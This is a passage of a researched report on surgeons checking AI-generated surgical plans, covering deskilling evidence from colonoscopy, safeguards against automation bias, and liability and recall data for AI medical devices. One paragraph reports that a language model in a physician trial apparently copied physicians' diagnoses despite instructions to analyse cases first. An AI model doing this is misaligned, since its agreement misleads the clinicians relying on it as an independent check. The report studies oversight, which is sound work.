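Independent plans can be used to estimate both *e* and *d*. A second surgeon plans a sample of cases from the scans without seeing the AI's proposal, and a third person checks each difference against the images. This also catches faults that nobody thought to plant, but it takes a surgeon's time for every case in the sample. Two surgeons will often differ by preference, so the comparison works best for things that can be checked on a scan, such as the position of a landmark or the course of an artery.

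Logs take less work to collect, and software can collect them for every patient. The spinal study kept the proposal, the revised plan and the implant sizes, so a hospital can separate changes made at approval from those made in the operating room. A fuller log would also record which images the surgeon opened and for how long. A surgeon who approved a lung plan without opening the original scan, for example, cannot have checked the vessel map against it.

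A surgeon may open an image without understanding it, or understand it and still make the wrong decision. In the 2023 radiotherapy study, one therapist named every planted error aloud and explained the danger of each, but was then distracted by the surroundings and approved all the scans.

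## Does using AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

To recognise a faulty plan, a surgeon often has to work out the right one, for example by tracing the vessels on a scan to find one missing from the 3D model. Surgeons who always start from a finished model get little practice at this. If they get worse at it, they will approve more faulty plans even if the software makes no more errors than before.

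Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after working with AI. Clinicians can also do badly without AI because they never learned the skill, or because they have grown used to help and concentrate less when it is switched off. Their attention might return within days, but regaining or learning a skill takes practice. No published study seems to have measured any of these effects in surgical planning, and most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy.

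### Fewer growths found in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience. In late 2021, the centres introduced a program that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, the program was on some days and off others, so the endoscopists still did many examinations without it.

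The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the program arrived with 648 from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the program arrived, while the endoscopists were getting used to it. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a cancer or at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

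The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. The fall therefore seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a change.

The before-and-after comparison shows that the rate fell, but it cannot show whether AI use was the cause, because the study had no group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without ever using AI.

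### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The endoscopists may have spent less time on each patient, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection of the bowel took.

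*Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, gives a little evidence against this explanation. Without AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three patients of the day and 40.9% of later ones. With AI, the rate dropped from 49.9% in the first three to 39.9% in later ones. Unaided detection can evidently stay steady through a long list of patients, but the analysis compared patients within a day and did not cover months of heavier work.

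Patients examined after AI was introduced were also slightly younger (median age 59, versus 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was at least 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, because it was unknown for 37% of patients.

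The fall also varied greatly between centres. The table gives the unaided detection rates, with the later ones calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −1 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −4 |

Centres 1 and 3 had the highest initial rates and the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. With about 200 patients per centre, chance alone could shift a rate by several points. But regression to the mean should also have raised the lowest rates, which instead fell slightly.

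The results on days with AI are harder to reconcile with a simple loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points. If the only change had been in the endoscopists' unaided ability, they might have been expected to do at least as well with AI as they had before. They found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, though after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. Either something such as workload lowered detection on all days, or the endoscopists had become less careful even when using AI.

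Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, randomised trials comparing work with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

### No lasting loss in Norway or Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens when AI is taken away completely. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

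| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its original rate. The less experienced group appears to have kept some of its gain, but almost all of the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for which endoscopist had done each colonoscopy. Three members of the group who started with below-average rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

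The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. Among the experienced endoscopists, the margin of error allows for a true fall to about 23%. They also did no better with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. And because the trial excluded polyps under 5 mm, it would have missed a decline limited to polyps of that size.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once endoscopists stop using AI.

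That does not explain the results in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). A hospital in Yokohama had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, and, as in Poland, the endoscopists worked both with and without it. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists whose initial detection rate was at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same.

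In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team suggests that the better endoscopists may have learned from the AI, but says the design makes it hard to separate such learning from the AI's direct effects. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. This is less of a problem for the Polish study because it covered only six months, but a sudden event, such as the suspension of screening, can more easily distort a short study.

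### Lost skill or less attention?

Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced endoscopists were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same argument, they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. If AI did cause the fall, reduced attention is a more plausible explanation.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Budzyń and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Neither study shows that the habit persists when doctors know the AI is off. El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, consider it uncertain whether changes in focus or gaze explain the Polish result.

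van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, prefer the term "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors who no longer have to search every frame may spend more effort on exposing the whole lining or deciding which growths matter. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether the endoscopists had improved at anything else. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors say their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

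A skill may disappear over a longer period. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes accountants who had relied on automated software for more than a decade. When the software was removed, many had forgotten how to do routine tasks. No study of doctors using AI has lasted nearly that long.

### Can trainees learn from AI?

Trainees who start with AI may never acquire the skill needed to check it, which experienced surgeons risk losing. The most direct evidence comes from programming. According to Qazinform, researchers at the AI company Anthropic randomised 52 software engineers to complete a coding task with or without an AI assistant. Both groups finished the task, but in a quiz afterwards the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group had particular trouble finding and diagnosing errors, the part of the work most like approving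 a surgical plan. However, the quiz followed a single task, so it reveals little about the effect of years of training.

In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that colonoscopy trainees will wait for the software's markings and never develop a systematic way of searching the bowel. The only study of doctors trained with AI found the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists in Poland who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each performed without AI after training.

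The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. For sessile lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss, the rates were 12.5% and 7.1%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though 38% of the inspection times were missing. This may be because frequent alerts in training had taught them to look carefully.

This evidence is weaker than the 6,000 patients make it look, because the comparison is between only three AI-trained doctors and three others. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had outperformed all three others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The doctors were also not randomised, so the groups may have differed in talent or teaching.

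Randomised trials have mostly tested trainees while they were using AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI raised detection and identified its effect on later unaided performance as the priority for research. Surgical planning also lacks evidence on later unaided performance. In the lung trial by Liao and colleagues, 3D models shortened the critical phase of the operation most for junior surgeons, but this does not show whether those surgeons became better at reading a scan without a model.

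The case for AI as a teacher is stronger when the trainee does the work and the software gives feedback. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI could adjust the difficulty of a simulated operation, point out repeated mistakes and let trainees rehearse emergencies they might otherwise never meet. It cites randomised trials from before the current AI era in which virtual-reality practice improved trainees' performance in real operations. Trainees in those trials learned by doing the task themselves, so the results may not apply to a program that gives them a finished plan.

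### What surgeons infer from colonoscopy

In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026), orthopaedic surgeons Vaishya and Vaish argue that planning software differs from earlier technology because it proposes a decision. A navigation system shows the surgeon where an implant is, while an AI system may recommend where to put it. They imagine a trainee who sees a complex fracture's classification and a recommended way to fix it before studying the scan. The trainee may become good at verifying answers without learning to produce them. Vaishya and Vaish accept that AI can also help trainees by organising information and pointing out what they missed.

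This is a reasonable argument about how people learn, but its evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy and diagnosis, not orthopaedics. Vaishya and Vaish write that detection fell when endoscopists returned to unaided practice after a period with AI. But the Polish endoscopists had not stopped using AI, and the Norwegian endoscopists who had stopped showed no significant decline.

Velicki and colleagues are more cautious about heart surgery. They consider it plausible that AI erodes surgeons' manual skill there, but say nobody has established this. They say the critical test of training is whether a trainee still performs well once the guidance is removed.

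How far colonoscopy results apply to planning depends on the task. Looking for a vessel that the software left out is a visual search, much like looking for a polyp. Choosing an implant size relies more on measurement and judgement, and the colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about either. Endoscopists also have to find growths while moving a camera through the bowel, whereas a surgeon can study a scan for as long as the schedule allows.

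Even a moderate loss could matter if it did carry over. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty and surgeons catch 80% of the faults, so they approve ten faulty plans. If their detection fell by about a fifth, as the Polish rate did, they would catch 63% and approve 18 or 19. If they also changed 2% of sound plans by preference in both cases, the modification rate would fall only from 5.9% to about 5%, and a hospital could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in the software.

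Some doctors doubt that losing an old skill is always a problem. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says the technology improved over the next 15 to 20 years until they could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

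The comparison with keyhole surgery is weaker for approving plans. Keyhole surgeons needed open surgery less often as their tools improved, but a surgeon who approves AI plans is supposed to use planning skill on every patient. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist interviewed in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, argues that AI differs from earlier tools because it needs long-term human supervision. A model's performance can change as conditions change, so someone has to be able to tell when it gets worse.

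## Which safeguards make checking more effective?

A surgeon who is able to find a fault in a plan may still approve the plan because it looks convincing or a proper check takes too long. Possible safeguards include delaying when the plan appears on screen and asking a second person to review it. Researchers have tested many of these safeguards on doctors making diagnoses or choosing drug treatment, and a few on the physicists who check radiotherapy plans. Hardly any of these experiments involved surgeons, and none tested the approval of a surgical plan.

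### Deciding before seeing the plan

A surgeon who writes down an implant size before seeing the software's choice can compare the two. Psychologists call this kind of measure a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as other examples. It also reports that, in earlier research, stricter measures improved decisions but made the software less pleasant to use.

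Forcing measures can also make people reject good advice, and sometimes they do not work at all. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment in which these measures reduced reliance on both wrong and correct predictions, so people did about as well as they would have without AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

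In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 70 US physicians. One group could use a language model from the start of each written case. The other group answered first, then saw the model's opinion and a summary of where it differed from their own. The group with AI from the start scored 85% and the group that answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians working without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group with AI from the start did significantly better than the group that answered first. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half if physicians who had not followed the instructions are excluded.

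The trial provides little evidence about protection from bad advice, because the researchers planted no errors and the model scored about 90% by itself. It did reveal a design fault: the model seems to have copied from the physician's answers, although the researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Planning software should therefore finish its plan before it receives the surgeon's measurements, because its agreement means little if it could have copied them.

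Doctors who decide first may also hold on to their mistakes. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. Dermatologists who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Those who were right switched to the AI's wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). The net gain was 57 correct answers out of about 5,350, or one percentage point.

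The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show that deciding first caused this stubbornness. The endoscopists in the Barrett's video trial also judged each case before seeing the AI's output, yet they changed their minds much more readily, whether the advice was right or wrong. Evidently, the order alone does not determine how doctors respond when they and the AI disagree.

### Showing uncertainty

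If software shows a confidence level for each plan, a surgeon can spend more time on the doubtful ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes one such design for physicians using a language model. It combines the model's average accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

A confidence figure can mislead when the model gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers and radiography students. They deliberately used a model that did badly on these images. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations and missed one abnormality with 99.3% confidence. Participants saw the model's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. Their accuracy rose from 49.2% to 62.6% when the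 model was right and fell from 62.3% to 57.5% when it was wrong.

The experiment had no version without the percentage, so it cannot show whether including it helped or harmed. Nearly half the participants used phones, which are poor devices for reading X-rays.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. AI help brought no average improvement, because the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. AI help worked best when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, and uncertain AI output made radiologists perform worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads the laboratory behind the study, proposes showing AI advice only to clinicians who are unsure. For surgery, this suggests withholding a plan the AI is unsure of until the surgeon has made their own, instead of displaying it with a warning, but nobody seems to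 have tried that.

### Giving explanations

In theory, a doctor can use an explanation to find the flaw in bad advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* with the 19 intensive-care physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked in the simulated ward described earlier. Beside each recommended drug dose, the screen showed four explanations: how much better the dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on the risk of death, the patient data that influenced it most, and similar cases from the model's training data.

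The extra attention that physicians paid to the AI screen when the advice was unsafe went mostly to the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. The experiment therefore found no evidence that explanations helped physicians catch unsafe advice, but it was too small to rule this out. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not match how much they looked at each one, so a hospital will not learn whether surgeons use an explanation by asking whether they like it.

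Later studies suggest that the type of explanation matters. Rainey and colleagues also showed participants a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model. On abnormal X-rays, accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw it. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a report on a 2026 study, radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a more familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

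Explanations seem to help when they make checking the AI's answer less work than solving the problem alone. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under this condition. In a lung plan, linking each vessel in the 3D model to the scan slices that show where it branches might make checking easy enough, but a paragraph about how the network recognises arteries would not.

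Marking anatomy on the image may help some surgeons more than others. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomised study, surgeons tried to spot injuries in operation videos with or without AI highlighting. In one video, recognition was 6.7 percentage points higher with highlighting, but the true effect could plausibly range from 7 points worse to 21 points better. Surgeons without an advanced skills certificate did better with highlighting. Those with the certificate spotted the injury 70.4% of the time with highlighting and 84.6% without, possibly by chance or because the colours distracted them.

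### Describing a risk or recommending an action

Clinicians may be less influenced by a biased model when it describes a risk and leaves the choice to them than when it recommends an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians read summaries of mental-health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or the police. One model was deliberately biased and suggested the police more often for Black or Muslim men. When it recommended calling the police, the clinicians' odds of doing so were about 50% higher for these men than for others. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, the clinicians showed no significant bias.

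The milder wording also reduced the effect of good advice. An unbiased model's advice multiplied the odds that clinicians would call the police by 2.74 when worded as a recommendation and by 1.57 when worded as a flag.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) offered a larger choice of treatments and found a different result. The study gave 228 US critical-care physicians up to six difficult cases and randomised them to three kinds of advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The last column of the table shows how often physicians would have chosen one of the best treatments if they had always followed the advice.

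| What physicians saw | Chose a best treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats was significantly better or worse than no AI, but a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar but better treatment. Several wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with had made them think harder about the patient. Physicians who saw several options tended to pick one, whether or not the options were good.

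The number of choices may explain why the two experiments disagree. Clinicians responding to an emergency could only accept or reject the suggestion, whereas the sepsis physicians had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from and could adjust a bad suggestion. A knee plan with 14 adjustable values is more like the sepsis task. But clinicians can stop adjusting too early, as they did with the bladder outlines in Essen. Descriptive output can also sway doctors strongly, as in the myeloma experiment by Hussain and colleagues, where the model predicted outcomes without recommending a treatment.

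### Making corrections easy

If fixing a fault takes a lot of work, a reviewer may decide the plan is good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when this required extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a non-medical experiment in which online workers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves and planted the errors. Half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to find and type the right one.

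Workers who had to supply the right figure missed more errors, but they also changed fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who didn't have to, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. Making it easier to object therefore led to more objections, both correct and mistaken, without improving accuracy. It could still be worthwhile in surgery, where missing an artery does far more harm than spending a few minutes checking a sound plan.

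Making faults easy to correct does not help a reviewer who fails to see them. The workers caught 82% of wrong digits, but only 31% of the errors they could not recognise without understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference.

In surgical planning, a surgeon could reject a vessel map with one click and have a technician redraw it. Software can also make redrawing easier. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* describes programs that redraw an outline after the user clicks a point, scribbles on the missing part or draws a loop around it. Studies still need to test whether clinicians correct more faults with these tools.

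### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching faults that the first one missed. If a surgeon misses 20 of 100 faulty plans, a colleague who catches 80% of those leaves four undetected. But if both look at the same convincing 3D model, the colleague may catch only 30%, leaving 14. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, similarly notes that arbitration, in which another reader settles disagreements, cannot correct an AI error that the human readers share.

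Breast screening provides the most evidence, because two readers often examine each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader was either AI or a radiologist. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI, which suggests that radiologists are more willing to overrule software than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. The study also cites a trial in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The number of cancers found held steady, but 38% more cases went to arbitration.

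Junior doctors may benefit most from being able to ask for help. In the intensive-care simulation, Festor and colleagues found that junior physicians wanted a second opinion 70% of the time and senior ones 28%. The two groups stopped unsafe recommendations or asked for a second opinion on them at about the same rate (94% and 91%).

The second reviewer also needs the right expertise. After physicists missed every gap in the radiotherapy outlines, Nealon and colleagues concluded that a radiation oncologist, who is trained to judge outlines, must review them.

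Software can do part of the checking. *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours* (Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues, 2024) describes a program, built from 490 accurate sets of head and neck outlines, that flags unusual outlines for a human reviewer. Such a program can examine every plan and is not subject to fatigue, but it may also flag a correct outline when the patient's anatomy is unusual.

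### Training, planted errors and unaided practice

Training in AI's limits seems insufficient on its own, since physicians with 20 hours of it still followed planted errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a shorter course in which 185 medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot, but the exercise cannot isolate the lecture's effect because every student had attended it.

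Planted errors could train reviewers as well as test them, if someone tells them afterwards what they missed. No trial of this seems to exist for surgical plans. Feedback may be essential. In a study by Beck and colleagues, half of the workers saw three wrong suggestions in a row at the start, without being told they were wrong, and later caught no more errors than workers who had started with three correct ones. In the prostate study by Court and colleagues, one physicist who had never commented on margins began to object to them after learning that margins were the issue, though the added objections were not necessarily sound.

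Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skill needed for checking, but nobody has compared surgeons who work this way with surgeons who do not. The endoscopists in Poland were already working without AI on some days, and their unaided detection rate still fell, so unaided days may not be enough. Planning a few cases from the scan alone and then comparing the result with the software's plan would at least give a surgeon feedback.

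Participants in the study by Court and colleagues ranked remedies for wrong safety margins. They put safe default values first, then alerts when somebody changes a default, checklists, automatic verification, training and, last, warnings in the user guide. The ranking came from a discussion, not an experiment, but it favours measures that work even if the reviewer forgets the training. A checklist helped in the earlier study by Nealon and colleagues, though practice may account for some of the gain.

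### A worked approval step

The following example combines several of these measures for a knee replacement in a patient with an old screw in the lower thigh bone. The numbers are invented.

Before any plan appears, the screen shows a warning that streaks from the screw cross the back of the thigh bone, where the software finds the landmarks for rotation. The surgeon then marks those landmarks on the scan, which gives a rotation of 3.0 degrees, and enters the leg axis and the two implant sizes. The software shows its plan only after these steps, having finished it earlier without access to the surgeon's entries.

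The sizes and leg axis agree, but the software's rotation of 5.3 degrees differs by 2.3 degrees. The screen highlights the difference and opens the slice that shows both sets of landmarks. One of the software's points lies 2 mm away from the bone, on a streak in the image. On a line 50 mm long, that error accounts for the whole difference. The surgeon drags the point back onto the bone, and the software recalculates the plan.

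| Part of the step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Warning about the image before the plan | Inference; researchers have tested input checks, but not how such a warning affects approval |
| Surgeon measures first | Tested in diagnosis, with mixed results |
| Software plans without seeing the measurements | Inference from a language model that copied physicians' answers |
| Differences highlighted | Untested for surgical plans; similar cues failed in radiotherapy |
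| Link to the relevant slice | Inference from studies in which explanations helped if they made checking easier |
| Easy correction | Tested on online workers, who caught more errors but also made more needless changes |

When planning lung surgery, the surgeon would trace the segment's arteries, veins and airway on the scan before seeing the 3D model. The software would then highlight any vessel that appears in only the tracing or only the model, which could reveal an artery missing from the model.

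The highlighting needs care because reviewers can ignore information in front of them. Court and colleagues added "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the faulty radiotherapy targets, then added a reference outline to the plans, but neither change helped. A highlight that the surgeon has to respond to before approving the plan might work better. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI for gallbladder surgery, advises designers to avoid "green-light" wording that seems to authorise a cut, and to let surgeons hide the overlay and record their disagreement.

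The absence of a warning can also mislead clinicians. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists read all the mammograms tagged "normal" in one program, then switched to another for the rest. They did this partly for convenience, but it shows that a label can change how doctors work before they open an image. The approval screen should therefore avoid marking scans that have no warning as "safe".

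Too many highlights would cause alert fatigue. If the software compared all 14 values in a knee plan and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about half of all sound plans would have at least one. With four values, the share would be 19%. The comparison should therefore leave out values that depend on the surgeon's preference. The threshold for highlighting a value also has to be larger than the difference a surgeon would get by measuring the same knee twice.

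The other main drawback of checking is the time it takes. Suppose the surgeon's measurements take five minutes and catch one in ten faulty plans. Of 1,000 plans, 100 come with an image warning, and 40 of those are faulty. Another 45 faulty plans are among the 900 without a warning.

| Plans measured | Extra time | Faulty plans caught | Time per faulty plan caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 83 hours | 8.5 | 10 hours |
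| The 100 with a warning | 8 hours | 4 | 2 hours |
| The 900 without a warning | 75 hours | 4.5 | 17 hours |

Measuring only the scans with a warning would cut the time needed by 90%, but would lose more than half of the benefit. A hospital might accept that for implant sizes, which the surgeon can change during the operation, but not for a lung artery that the surgeon could cut by mistake.

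## Who answers for an approved plan that harms a patient?

In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA received at least 100 after the change, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation that appeared in Tuoi Tre News in February. The reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Spinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and two others had strokes after damage to a major artery.

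Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any injury. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

No court seems to have ruled yet on who is liable for a faulty AI-generated surgical plan. This section therefore draws on device records, legislation, professional guidance and an experiment about chemotherapy.

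### Why the TruDi reports do not settle the cause

Reuters did not report how many operations used TruDi in either period, so the rise from eight reports to 100 is hard to interpret. If surgeons used TruDi 12.5 times as often after the change, the rate of reports per operation stayed the same, but if they used it twice as often, the rate rose about sixfold.

The number of reports can also rise without any change in the device, because people may become more willing to report problems. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Many reports lack detail, and the agency warns against using them alone to assign blame. Even a real rise in the rate would not show that AI was the cause, since other parts of the system or the mix of patients could have changed in the same years.

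Most reports about AI devices do not mention the software. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of them (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. An investigation's findings can also differ from the original report. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one event, though the company was judging its own product.

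Most of the TruDi injury reports allegedly involved errors in displaying an instrument's location. A navigation system has to match the patient's head to the scan and then track the instrument as it moves. If either step goes wrong, the instrument appears in the wrong place on the screen, even if the plan is perfect. The AI feature that Acclarent advertised instead identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

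A path drawn through an artery would be a planning error, which the surgeon could find before the operation by comparing the path with the scan. A false instrument position appears during the operation, when the surgeon has less time and may be working millimetres from the artery. TruDi is therefore weak evidence about how well surgeons check plans, even if the AI contributed to the injuries. The reports do not establish whether the AI affected the tracking.

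Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. The same surgeon, then a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. One suit alleges that TruDi misled the surgeon. The other alleges that Acclarent knew or should have known that the AI made the system unreliable, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because a court order protects the supporting records. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026, and no ruling in either seems to have been reported since.

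### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is usually better evidence of a fault than a single report, because the manufacturer has had to identify a problem and act on it. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%).

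The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a fault shared by several devices counts several times in the total of 182. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors, the category closest to a wrong implant size or a missing vessel.

Lee and colleagues also found that 79 events (43%) happened within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. Short follow-up may partly explain this, since a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year. The early risk looks smaller when counted by device, with an estimated 3.4% of devices recalled within one year and 8.2% within five.

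Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for factors such as the type of manufacturer and the medical specialty. A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. They recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. The pattern was weaker after adjustment. Devices with missing information about such studies had a 39% higher risk of recall, with a plausible range from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high.

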